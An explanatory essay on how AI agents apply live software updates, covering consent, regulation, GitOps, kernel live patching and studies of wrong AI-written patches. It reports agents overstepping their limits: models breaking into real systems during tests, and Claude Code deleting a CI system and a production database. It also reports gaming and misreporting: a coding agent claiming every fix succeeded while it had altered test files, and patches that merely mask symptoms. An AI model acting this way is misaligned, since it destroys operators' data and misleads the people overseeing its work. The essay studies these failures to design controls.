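Shirudo requests the operator's approval, but a change may harm someone other than the operator. For example, a hosting company may run the server for a retailer's shop. If the hosting company applies the CopyFail mitigation and the retailer's backup program needs the blocked socket, the retailer loses its backups because of a decision it had no part in.

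Asking every shopper would be impractical. They all depend on the same kernel, so they can't each have their own version, and one refusal would leave them all exposed. They also have no way to judge a shield. A contract with the retailer is more sensible. It can let the hosting company apply security fixes at once but require it to give notice and agree a date before removing a feature. The retailer has then consented to a class of changes and knows whom to hold responsible.

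Individual consent makes more sense when each person has their own device, because one owner's refusal doesn't stop anyone else's update. Even then, an owner who declines a fix for their car's brakes puts other road users at risk, and attackers can use an unpatched home router against strangers.

The technical setup can also determine, before anyone has discussed it, who is able to authorise changes. Whoever controls the machine when it starts can choose the trusted keys and seal the list. On a company's own servers, this is the operator. Linuxiac reports that Shirudo's developers also intend it for embedded devices, such as factory equipment, where the manufacturer may control the start-up process. The factory might then be unable to remove a shield that was stopping its production line, even though it owned the machine. Buyers who care about this should ask before the purchase who will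 hold the keys.

### How four laws divide the decision

Laws on vehicles, connected products, medical devices and AI already deal with software that changes after sale. They give the decision to different people:

| Law | Who has to agree | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 (vehicles) | The approval authority, if the update affects approved features; the user only has to be informed | In force since January 2021 |
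| EU Cyber Resilience Act (connected products) | Nobody for each update, but the user can opt out of automatic ones | In force since December 2024; the duties on updates apply from 11 December 2027 |
| US rules on predetermined change control plans (medical devices) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), once, for a plan of changes | In force since December 2022 |
| Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act (high-risk AI) | Whoever carries out the first assessment, once, for changes fixed in advance | In force since August 2024, with a later start for the duties on high-risk systems |

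UN Regulation 156 requires a vehicle manufacturer to tell the user about a wireless update before it runs, including its purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions and how long it should take. The regulation doesn't require the user's consent. It defines users to include the driver, the owner and the staff of a fleet manager, but doesn't specify which of them the manufacturer should tell. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. If finishing the update takes skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, a person with that skill must be present or in control.

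The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to giving users a choice. Where automatic security updates are suitable, manufacturers must turn them on by default, but they must also offer an easy way to opt out and let users postpone updates temporarily. Where technically feasible, they must provide security fixes separately from new features. This matters for consent because a user who has to accept a redesigned product to get an urgent fix has little choice. According to the Act's recitals, automatic updates may be unsuitable for industrial systems, where an unexpected change could interrupt operations.

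Under American rules for medical devices, the FDA can authorise a class of changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a plan along with its device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. For devices that use AI, FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain software that looks for tumours in scans if the new version finds at least as many as the old one on a fixed set of tests. The statute also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the changes.

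The EU AI Act has a similar but narrower rule. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined the changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For many kinds of high-risk system, the provider carries out that assessment itself, so the changes may go ahead without anyone outside the company agreeing to them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

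These laws mostly govern those who make or sell products, so none of them would normally apply to a company that lets an agent put a shield on its own search server. The company has to design its own form of consent, and the FDA's approach seems the most useful model. It lets many changes go ahead quickly, but an outside body has examined both the limits on those changes and the method of testing them.

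### Permission given in advance

An operator who wants an agent to act at night or within seconds has to consent beforehand to a class of changes. The wording of that class matters because permission to "make small improvements to quotas" leaves the agent to decide what counts as small, whereas a short script can enforce a limit such as "the agent may change one user's quota by up to 10% a day".

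Even the second rule is too loose. An agent that raises the same quota by 10% every day for 30 days multiplies it by about 17 without breaking the rule. The operator should measure the limit from the quota that a person last approved, so that a series of permitted steps can't add up to a change that nobody would have allowed.

A good advance approval would also specify what evidence a change needs and how long it may last. For example, an operator might allow any shield that only rejects malformed input to one named service, refuses no legitimate requests when tested on a day of recorded traffic, and expires after two weeks unless a person renews it. Without an expiry date, operators may forget to remove a temporary shield once the real patch is in place. A person should decide whether to allow any change outside these terms.

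The agent shouldn't decide whether a change falls within its permission. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. An agent given permission for one situation can therefore keep acting on it in another. Such cases can also be hard to find afterwards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident.

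The operator can reduce this risk by enforcing permission outside the agent. An agent that mistakes a production server for a test machine can still write a shield and try to load it there, but the production kernel will reject the shield because it has only the staging key's signature. This protection depends on the operator having set up the keys correctly, just as the security tests depended on someone having disconnected the internet. The operator should therefore regularly try to load an unapproved shield and confirm that the kernel rejects it.

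## The view that agents should replace systems, not patch them

An operator can also keep an agent away from the running system. The agent edits a written description of the system, including which programs should run and with which settings. Ordinary deployment software then replaces the running system with a new one built from the description.

The agent could add the quota by replacing the session servers instead of patching them. New servers would take all new sessions, and each old server would shut down after its last session closed. Old and new code would never share a record or a lock, so neither the misread quota nor the deadlock could happen. But if the agent's description set every quota to zero, the new servers would still refuse every transfer.

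### How servers drift from their description

Engineers began replacing servers instead of patching them because manual fixes kept making servers unmanageable. *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (Fowler, 2013) describes how this happens. During an outage, someone edits a configuration file by hand, intending to add the edit to the official setup later. After years of such fixes, nobody knows everything the server depends on, so people are afraid to change or replace it. Fowler proposed never changing a server after creating it, an approach he called immutable infrastructure. To upgrade, the operator builds a new server and discards the old one.

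*Phoenix Server* uses the term configuration drift for ad hoc changes that nobody records. Some tools counter drift by reapplying a configuration description to each server at intervals. *Configuration Synchronization* (2013) explains that this only partly works because teams describe the small part of a server that matters most to them and leave the rest at its defaults. If somebody adds a file that isn't in the description, the tool leaves it there.

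The order of changes can matter too. In *Why Order Matters*, Traugott and Brown (2002) pointed out that an administrative tool runs on the machine it is changing, so one change can affect how the tool makes the next. They predicted that the cheapest way to keep two machines identical is to make the same changes to both in the same order. As a test, they suggested asking how the oldest, most complex machine would be rebuilt if it were destroyed. A well-managed operation could replay years of changes in an hour, unattended, and would need backups only for users' data. Rebuilding a server this way is much harder if an agent has improvised repairs on it while it was live.

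A patch that exists only in memory is an especially awkward kind of drift. A machine that is off during the update never receives it, one that restarts loses it, and comparing the machines' disks wouldn't reveal the difference. However, this is an objection to unrecorded patches more than to live patching itself, since an operator can list a supplier's Linux live patch in the description and have every machine load it at startup.

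### Keeping the system equal to its record

GitOps applies the same idea continuously. The operator keeps the description in Git, a system that stores every version of a set of files, and a program called a controller makes the running system match it. OpenGitOps, a project that publishes standards for the method, lists four principles:

- The description states the desired result, such as "run five copies", instead of the steps to reach it.
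- The store keeps a complete history and never alters old versions.
- Software fetches the description automatically.
- Software keeps comparing the real system with the description and correcting differences.

The history helps with audits. Red Hat, which sells GitOps software, says that regulated companies must be able to show who started each change and whether they had permission, and that this should apply to AI agents too. But because the controller continuously corrects the running system, it may undo an emergency fix that an engineer makes there directly, unless the engineer also changes the description.

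HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes first-hand how a company adopted this rule for agents after an accident. Its author gave Claude Code direct access to the company's Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together to run programs. While his plane was taking off from Heathrow, the agent deleted the system that builds and tests the company's code. The agent's credential for resizing a disk also permitted deletions.

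The company's agents now have access only to the Git repository. They can open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a person reviews and merges. When a disk was about to fill up, an agent proposed a one-line change that raised its size from 8 gigabytes to 20. The author merged it, and the controller enlarged the disk without restarting anything.

HelixML sells the agent software, and the author acknowledges that this was an easy case. Strictly speaking, it was also a live update, since the disk grew while in use. The view therefore combines two rules that an operator could adopt separately: record every change before making it, and replace running systems instead of modifying them. The first rule is much easier to follow. It also makes rollback clearer, because restoring the old description restores the old system. If an operator instead undoes a change directly on the cluster,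 the faulty version stays in the description and can be applied again.

### Letting the model choose a value but not edit the file

An agent that can only edit the description may still damage it. Kubernetes descriptions use YAML, a text format in which indentation affects the meaning, and one file can contain many nearly identical lines. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, proposed that the model should decide what to change but never write the file. Instead, it fills in a short form. For the session server, the form might contain:

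```
kind:       Deployment
name:       session-server
field:      container "server", setting "DEFAULT_QUOTA_MB"
new value:  500
reason:     users are reaching the limit too early
```

An ordinary program then makes the edit:

1. It searches the repository for the component with that kind and name.
2. It follows the path to the field. It finds items in lists by name, because their positions may change.
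3. It asks a YAML parser exactly where the old value starts and ends, replaces those characters, and copies everything else unchanged.
4. It shows the resulting difference and, on a second request, opens a pull request. It has no code for merging one, and an automatic test checks that nobody adds any.

The program makes no change if it can't find the field or can't identify the right one among several candidates. The code that finds and replaces the value is only about 150 lines long.

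Davineni compared this with letting a model write the text. Each method attempted 83 changes, such as setting a memory limit or the number of copies to run, and repeated each change five times. The models were Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable one. They either rewrote the whole file or wrote a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, and some surrounding lines to show where.

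| Method | Correct with Gemini 3.7 Flash | Correct with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites the whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Model writes a diff, applied strictly | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| The same, with up to two retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Program replaces the value | 100% | 100% |

When Flash rewrote the file, it usually altered unrelated lines, and its diffs averaged 921 lines. Sonnet failed in only 10 of 415 attempts. Those failures involved six changes that it made correctly on other attempts, so a successful trial didn't guarantee that the same request would work again. In an early run, Sonnet appeared to succeed only 2.4% of the time because a limit on output length was cutting its files short, which Davineni discovered and corrected.

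The low scores for diffs are also partly misleading. Most of the diffs had the right content but the wrong line numbers, and a more tolerant tool could apply them. Davineni collected another 415 diffs from Sonnet and tried applying them with GNU patch, a standard tool. It applied 82.4% correctly, but in 14.0% of cases it made the change in the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring line without reporting an error. When it also ignored differences in spacing, these silent errors rose to 20.2%. A diff that changes a processor limit from 100 to 200, for example, may fit several components whose surrounding lines look the same. A stricter tool, which ignored line numbers but required the surrounding text to match in only one place, applied 67.5% correctly and none wrongly.

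When no one is supervising the program, a refusal is better than a silent error, and Davineni's design handles this well. In a separate test with deliberately difficult requests, the program made every change it should have made and refused 88.9% of those it should have refused. It failed on YAML aliases, which let one part of a file reuse a value defined in another. It edited the original definition instead of refusing.

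The program got a perfect score in the main comparison, but it received the correct field and value directly, while the models had to work from a description in English. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often a model would fill in the form wrongly. About 80 of the 83 changes were in a single file, so the models' error rates could be quite different elsewhere. Davineni plans to repeat the comparison on at least 50 repositories.

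The design guarantees that the file will contain the requested change and no other. It doesn't check whether the change is wise, so a bad choice by the model will go through unless a reviewer catches it. If the model sets a quota to zero, the program will write the zero correctly and keep the surrounding comments. HelixML's author says that reviewing a one-line difference takes ten seconds, which is long enough to read the new number but perhaps not to work out whether it will cause problems for customers. The method also works only on single values that already exist, so it can't add a component or change a program's code.

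### When the record is wrong

Replacing a system involves deleting the old one, so the deployment software needs an accurate record of what to delete. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes what happened in February 2026 when this record was missing. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a description. Terraform lists the real resources it manages in a state file, which he had left on an old computer.

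Without the file, Terraform began creating everything again, as if nothing existed. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete the duplicates. He then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current file with the old one and ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in it. That included the production database, with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

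Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. The agent also contributed to the accident by running the command, and Grigorev by letting it. He had also put two projects under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised against it. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

Amazon may have had a similar problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that in December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI and said the incident affected one cost-reporting service in one region. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can only carry out a bad decision if it has the necessary access.

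Both cases show that "build a new one" is a dangerous instruction for an agent that can also remove the old one, though neither is a fair test of the strict view, which wouldn't have let the agents delete anything themselves. The operator should protect the data separately and keep the old system until the new one is working. Keeping it a while longer also helps with a concern InfoQ raised in a discussion with Fowler and others, that easy replacement might discourage people from finding out why a server failed.

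### State that is expensive to lose

Supporters of live updating reply that many systems aren't easy to replace. *Immutable Server* (2013) concedes that data often has to outlive the server, and suggests moving the data to separate storage or to a database service that someone else maintains. This makes the server disposable, but whoever runs the database still has to update it.

*Instant OS Updates via Userspace Checkpoint-and-Restart* (Kashyap, Min and colleagues, 2016) cited Facebook's cache servers, which held about 120 gigabytes in memory and needed 90 to 100 minutes to refill after a restart. Operators may also put off such a restart until their next planned outage. Waiting for old work to finish can take a long time too. If one of the session server's users starts a transfer that lasts three days, the operator must either cut that user off or keep the old server running with whatever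 fault the new version fixes.

*Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes medical devices and industrial controls that are even harder to change, because they are certified only with a fixed set of software or their software is no longer supported. These devices are a poor argument for live patching, because a live patch would also change the certified software. Lee recommends isolating them on the network and placing a firewall in front of them to block known attacks.

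### Replacing the kernel beneath a running program

Kashyap and colleagues built KUP as a compromise, which replaces the whole kernel but keeps the programs' state. It saves a snapshot of each chosen program, including its memory and network connections. It then starts the new kernel directly from the old one, which skips most of the hardware checks in a normal restart. Once the new kernel has started its basic services, KUP restores the programs and they continue where they stopped.

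The snapshot contains a program's state in a form that doesn't depend on the kernel's internal records. The new kernel builds those records from scratch, so nobody has to write a state transformer for them. KUP could therefore install all 23 of the Ubuntu kernel updates that Kashyap and colleagues tried, while the live-patching tool kpatch could install only two. The comparison somewhat understates what kpatch can do, because most of these updates changed more than a thousand lines, far more than a typical security fix, and 11 of the updates hit errors in kpatch's build process that weren't inherent to live patching.

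KUP's main drawback is a longer pause. It updated a machine with 32 gigabytes of cached data in about three seconds, compared with less than a millisecond for Ksplice. Switching kernels took 2.4 seconds on a machine with four processor cores and 25.9 seconds on one with 80. Ordinary restarts were still slower, at 45 and 248 seconds.

Copying memory took up most of the time spent saving and restoring programs. KUP's fastest method avoids this by leaving the memory where it is and telling the new kernel not to overwrite it. But if the new kernel corrupts that memory, returning to the old kernel won't repair it. Saving the memory to disk is slower but makes rollback more dependable. When Kashyap and colleagues deliberately caused a failure after the switch, KUP returned to the old kernel, with a total interruption of about five seconds.

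Some state is outside KUP's control. Network connections survive only if the pause ends before the other side times out. A new kernel could also interpret restored state differently and silently corrupt a program, though Kashyap and colleagues hadn't seen this happen. And KUP replaces only the kernel, so the session server would resume with its old code and records, still without a quota.

Linux now has its own tools for this. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, version 6.16 added a way to pass memory from one kernel to the next, and version 6.19 added the Live Update Orchestrator, which coordinates the process. The All Systems Go! conference abstract *Seamless Upgrades with KHO, LUO, and systemd* (2026) describes initial support for files held in memory and expanding support for virtual machines and hardware devices.

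According to Tatashin's *Live Update Orchestrator*, if a step fails before the switch, the kernel can undo its preparations and cancel the update. If the final clean-up fails after the switch, the new kernel keeps the affected resources so that the operator can try again, and discards them at the next live update if the problem remains. The saved data has a format version, and two kernels are only guaranteed to be able to read each other's data if they support the same version. An operator who plans to return to the old kernel after a bad update therefore needs to test the switch in both directions.

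## Whether checks catch wrong changes written by AI

The four views differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about how many bad changes get past the available checks. If very few do, an operator can test each change, release it gradually and rely on rollback for any bad change that gets through. If many do, the operator needs a stronger check, an expert reviewer or a way to avoid live updates.

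A live update can fail because the operator applies a correct patch at the wrong moment, or because the patch itself is wrong. Simple timing rules prevent nearly all timing failures, but the usual tests are much worse at catching wrong patches. In studies from 2025 and 2026, between about a tenth and almost half of the AI-written patches that passed their tests were wrong.

### Correct patches at the wrong moment

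The best evidence on timing comes from *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing* (2012), in which Hayden, Smith and colleagues reported on 25 updates to three servers: OpenSSH, vsftpd and the chat server ngIRCd. The updates came from consecutive public releases, so the new code was already in ordinary use and any trouble was likely to come from switching to it.

They placed a possible update point before every function call. They then repeatedly ran each server's tests, such as logging in or uploading a file, and applied the update at a different point each time. They used only tests that both the old and new versions should pass.

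This gave 14.2 million combinations of test and update point. Many were duplicates, because if an update doesn't change a function, updating just before a call to it has the same effect as updating just after. Skipping the duplicates cut the number of runs by 87% to 96%, depending on the server, but OpenSSH alone still took about 600 hours of processor time.

| Timing rule | Moments allowed | Failures among them | Share of safe moments allowed |
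|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 million | 1.87 million (13%) | 100% |
| Con-freeness | 5.1 million | 49,075 (about 1 in 100) | 41% |
| Activeness safety | 2.9 million | 495 (about 1 in 6,000) | 24% |
| Hand-chosen points | 11,360 | 0 | 0.09% |

The shares in the last column follow from the study's detailed totals. Its text gives higher figures (68%, 59% and 0.14%), which don't fit those totals.

Failure rates varied widely between updates. One OpenSSH update caused 44,461 of the 49,075 failures under con-freeness, and applying it led to a failure at 46% of the moments the rule allowed. Seven updates that changed no data types or function types produced only three failures in about 3.6 million combinations, even with no timing rule. This is reassuring for small security fixes, which usually don't change types.

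Both automatic rules missed errors in which old and new code each did part of a job. In one vsftpd update, the programmers moved the line that tells the client an upload has succeeded from an inner function to the outer function that calls it. If the update took effect after the old outer function had started but before it called the inner one, the old outer function called the new inner function. Neither sent the message, so the client waited until it timed out. Con-freeness allowed the update at that point because no types had changed, but activeness safety prevented it because the outer function was still running.

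Activeness safety missed a different error in OpenSSH. The old server sent the client a packet containing a sequence number, and the client later sent the packet back. The new server expected the packet to contain two more numbers, so it couldn't read the packet if the update happened before the client returned it. Neither changed function was running at that moment, and no state transformer could convert a packet held on the client's computer.

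To choose update points by hand, Hayden and colleagues marked the top of each server's main loops, which gave one to three points per server. No test failed with updates at these points. Most passes through a loop took less than a millisecond, so an update would rarely have to wait long, although a large download could delay it. This method also took the least work. Activeness safety would at first have blocked every update, because each one changed `main`, which runs for as long as the server does.

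The perfect score could be luck, because even at activeness safety's failure rate, 11,360 tests would produce only about two failures. A better reason to trust these points is that a server that switches versions between requests handles each request entirely with one version.

The tests ran only about half of each server's code, and all three servers were single-threaded, so the session server's deadlock couldn't have occurred in them.

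### Four ways to build a patching system

Research on AI-written patches mostly concerns the other kind of failure. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 19 vulnerabilities in six large Java projects. Each system received the source code, the change that had introduced the vulnerability and an input that triggered it.

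A fixed workflow always follows the same steps: find the suspicious functions, ask the model for a patch, test it, and try again if it fails. A single agent decides which steps to take, using search, editing and testing tools. A multi-agent system divides the work among specialized agents, such as one that diagnoses the cause and another that writes the patch. The fourth design was Claude Code, a general coding agent that wasn't built for security work.

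| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 |

Claude Code did best, but its lead of three could be chance because the test had only 19 vulnerabilities. It also used the most tokens overall. On one vulnerability in Apache Commons Compress, it used about 217,000 tokens, compared with 78,000 for the multi-agent system with GPT-5 and 10,000 for the single agent with GPT-5. It usually finished in about ten minutes, while the other designs often took 20 to 30 when they had to repeat their steps.

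The systems failed in different ways. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, a badly formed address could send the software into an endless loop. Claude Code stopped after one change, having decided prematurely that it was enough. The multi-agent system fixed the loop, but only after calling its specialists 60 times, compared with five to eight times on most tasks. When the single agent failed, it often could not find the cause. On one task it read source code 138 times, made four edits and never ran a test.

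Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities, but when Xu and colleagues ran the full tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had modified the test files. This may be the most worrying result for live updates. An operator should therefore run the tests separately and keep the test files where the agent can't change them.

Even the figure of 16 successes may be too high, because a patch counted as correct if it stopped the known crash and passed the project's tests, with no expert review afterward.

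### The AI Cyber Challenge

The 19 vulnerabilities came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. According to Xu and colleagues, the finalists found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the competition, counts 63 in the scored projects.

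The finalists differed greatly in how often their patches were right. The winning system, Atlantis, had a patch accuracy of 83.8%, and the runner-up, Buttercup, had 79.2%. Two others managed only 31.7% and 23.3%, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks. One team reached 100%, perhaps because it filtered its patches strictly. Its checks included five minutes of fuzzing (running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see whether any cause a fault).

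Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler agents on all 63 vulnerabilities, using models from 2025. A patch passed if it compiled, stopped the known crash and passed the functional tests. Two experts then checked whether the passing patches were correct. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 vulnerabilities, but the experts judged 20 of them wrong. MultiRetrieval, a small agent taken from Atlantis, produced passing patches for 57, and the experts judged 26 of them wrong.

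Some of these patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. Others broke something that the tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours. Another prevented a memory error by removing the instruction that released the memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew.

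These results support having an expert approve each patch, but they also show how much work that takes. Running the models cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, while checking each agent's patches took a person-week. An operator who receives dozens of patches a day couldn't review them all this carefully.

### Newer models and harder checks

Newer models still write many patches that pass a simple test and are wrong. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The usual check is to run the one input known to crash the program and see whether it still does. They added three more:

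- They used fuzzing to find other inputs that triggered the same vulnerability, and the patch had to handle all of them.
- On harmless inputs, the patched program had to run without memory errors and produce the same output as a program with a correct patch.
- The patched program had to pass the project's own tests.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the known crash in 97.2% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. Of the 207 patches that passed the usual check, 81 failed a stricter one. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the success rate only to 61.5%.

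In 41 of those 81 patches, Codex added a check near the crash that blocked the known input but not others like it. Shen and colleagues describe an example from an earlier benchmark, involving mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the program crashed while looking for the list. The developers corrected the number, but the agent added a check where the crash happened, so similar calls could still crash and some others could silently return wrong answers.

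These failure rates are probably higher than an operator would see on ordinary vulnerabilities, because Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix was outside the functions named in the crash report. But easier benchmarks are biased toward lower failure rates. On an existing benchmark of public vulnerabilities, about 25% of agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own, which suggests that the models had seen some of the answers in training. For *PatchBench*, the researchers moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. Near-copies almost disappeared, as they presumably would with a newly discovered vulnerability.

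General bug fixes seem to do better than security patches. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, and it accepts a patch that passes the test files the developers changed when they fixed the problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) checked the accepted patches from three tools and found that 7.8% failed the project's other tests and 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix in at least one generated test.

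A patch that behaves differently can still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain cases, they estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. If all the undecided ones were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

| Patches | Check they had passed | Later judged wrong | How |
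|---|---|---|---|
| Three tools, in Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified's tests | about 11%, by extrapolation | wider tests, then manual inspection of a sample |
| Claude Code, in Zhang and colleagues | known crash and functional tests | 20 of 53 (38%) | two experts |
| MultiRetrieval, in Zhang and colleagues | known crash and functional tests | 26 of 57 (46%) | two experts |
| Codex, in Shen and colleagues | known crash | 81 of 207 (39%) | further automatic checks |
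| Codex, in Shen and colleagues | all the automatic checks | 7.1% | manual review |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies but gives no overall error rate, because the studies start from different sets of patches and define "correct" differently. Across the rows, the error rate depends heavily on the check. In *PatchBench*, the same agent's error rate falls from 39% after the weakest check to 7.1% after the strongest.

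Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs security flaws, is one of a group of systems that supplement a model with other tools. Xu and colleagues say these tools include fuzzing, formal verification and symbolic execution (Otter's method), and that such systems can write patches good enough for open-source projects to adopt. That standard is demanding because a project's maintainers have to accept the patch. But CodeMender is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each validation step contributes or whether the method would work as well on other software.

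### What stricter tests can't settle

The strongest check in *PatchBench* compares the patched program's output with that of a correctly patched version, which an operator who needed an agent's patch wouldn't have. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead. This would catch accidental changes but couldn't allow for behaviour that a good patch changes on purpose. The comparison still seems well worth making. When they removed the original output check, agents' scores rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points, and all 18 Codex patches that only this check had rejected were wrong.

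Having the agent write its own tests takes less work but is less reliable, because the agent may misunderstand the problem in the same way when it writes the patch and the tests. Wu and colleagues tested models' patches for 449 tasks, first with AI-generated tests and then with hidden ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden ones. The system then revised the patches that had failed the generated tests. This raised the number passing to 251, but 64 of those were wrong, so 22 more passing patches meant only eight more correct ones. GPT-4o gave a very similar result. Both models are old, but the risk remains for any agent that keeps revising a patch until its own tests pass. The operator should hold back some tests until the agent has finished.

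Additional tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues cite SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its developers found that for 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required incidental details of the original fix. After they corrected those tests, the strengthened tests still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Many of these patches were probably wrong, but the count doesn't show how many. A false rejection matters more in an emergency, because the vulnerable code stays in place while the agent tries again.

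Human reviewers can also disagree about whether a patch is right. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on 118. The developers didn't maintain the software, so they had to infer some of what it was supposed to do. An operator's own engineers may agree more often, but one engineer's approval is still weaker evidence than it may seem.

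### From an offline test to a running system

In all the patch studies, researchers tested programs offline. They rebuilt the program with the patch, started it afresh and gave it inputs, so the patched code never ran with records left from before the patch or with a function already in progress. Oracle's graphics fix did nothing on a machine where the driver had already loaded, but it could have passed such a test because the test would have loaded the driver again.

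The success rates are therefore best treated as an upper limit for live updates meant to be permanent. New code that gives wrong answers after a restart will usually give them after a live update too, and the update itself can fail in other ways. In the studies discussed here, no agent chose an update point or wrote a state transformer. Researchers wrote the transformers for the timing experiment by hand.

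The usual standard, that a patch should match the developers' repair, may be too strict for a temporary protection like Shirudo's shields. A shield only has to stop the attack without doing unacceptable damage. *CodeMechanic* (2026), which describes a system for writing such mitigations, applied both standards to 51 patches that had stopped a known exploit. A manual review found that 34 were acceptable mitigations, but only 17 of these matched the developers' repair. The 17 unacceptable patches broke something the program was supposed to do. A check near the crash may be good enough for a few days if it also blocks variants of the attack, which the operator can test by fuzzing.

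If an operator applies a wrong patch to 10,000 servers, all 10,000 have the fault. If the patch is correct but timing makes one switch in 6,000 fail, only one or two servers would fail. For a small security fix, checking the patch therefore deserves more effort than perfecting the timing rule. An update that changes data types needs more care with timing, as the OpenSSH example showed.

These success rates don't show whether the agent stayed within its limits while producing the patch. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, points out that security agents in general can solve their task and still exceed their permissions or work on a system they were supposed to leave alone. That matters little in a sealed test environment, but it could do serious harm on a production server.

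### Surveys of outages

Surveys at least concern production systems. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. According to the article, 81% reported that in the previous six months their organisation had at least one outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools. The article paraphrases the survey question instead of quoting it.

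This figure is weak evidence of how often AI-written changes fail. "Linked to" could mean that an agent wrote the faulty line, or only that someone used an AI tool somewhere in the work. The survey also counts organisations rather than changes, and a large organisation makes many changes. If one AI-written change in 1,000 caused an incident, a company that made 1,700 of them in six months would have an 82% chance of at least one incident. The result is therefore compatible with a very low failure rate. Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figure for human-written code, and Undo has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs debugging.

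The leaders surveyed also reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. This figure is presumably an estimate, since few companies could measure it. But if it is even roughly right, many of the people who approve AI-written changes are relying on tests to find errors they couldn't find themselves.

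## How much of a change can be undone

If even a tenth of the AI-written patches that pass their tests are wrong, an operator who relies on rollback will need it fairly often. Rollback can mean restoring the old code, restoring the data, or reversing effects outside the system, such as emails and payments.

Restoring the code is usually easy. An administrator can normally move a Linux kernel's tasks back to the old functions, and turning off a feature flag takes seconds. Restoring data is harder, because the new version has been changing it since the switch. The operator can't unsend an email and can only send a correction.

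Agents make it easier to confuse these levels. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world. If the agent emailed a customer after that point, the cut removes the agent's record of the email, but the customer still has it.

### The session server an hour later

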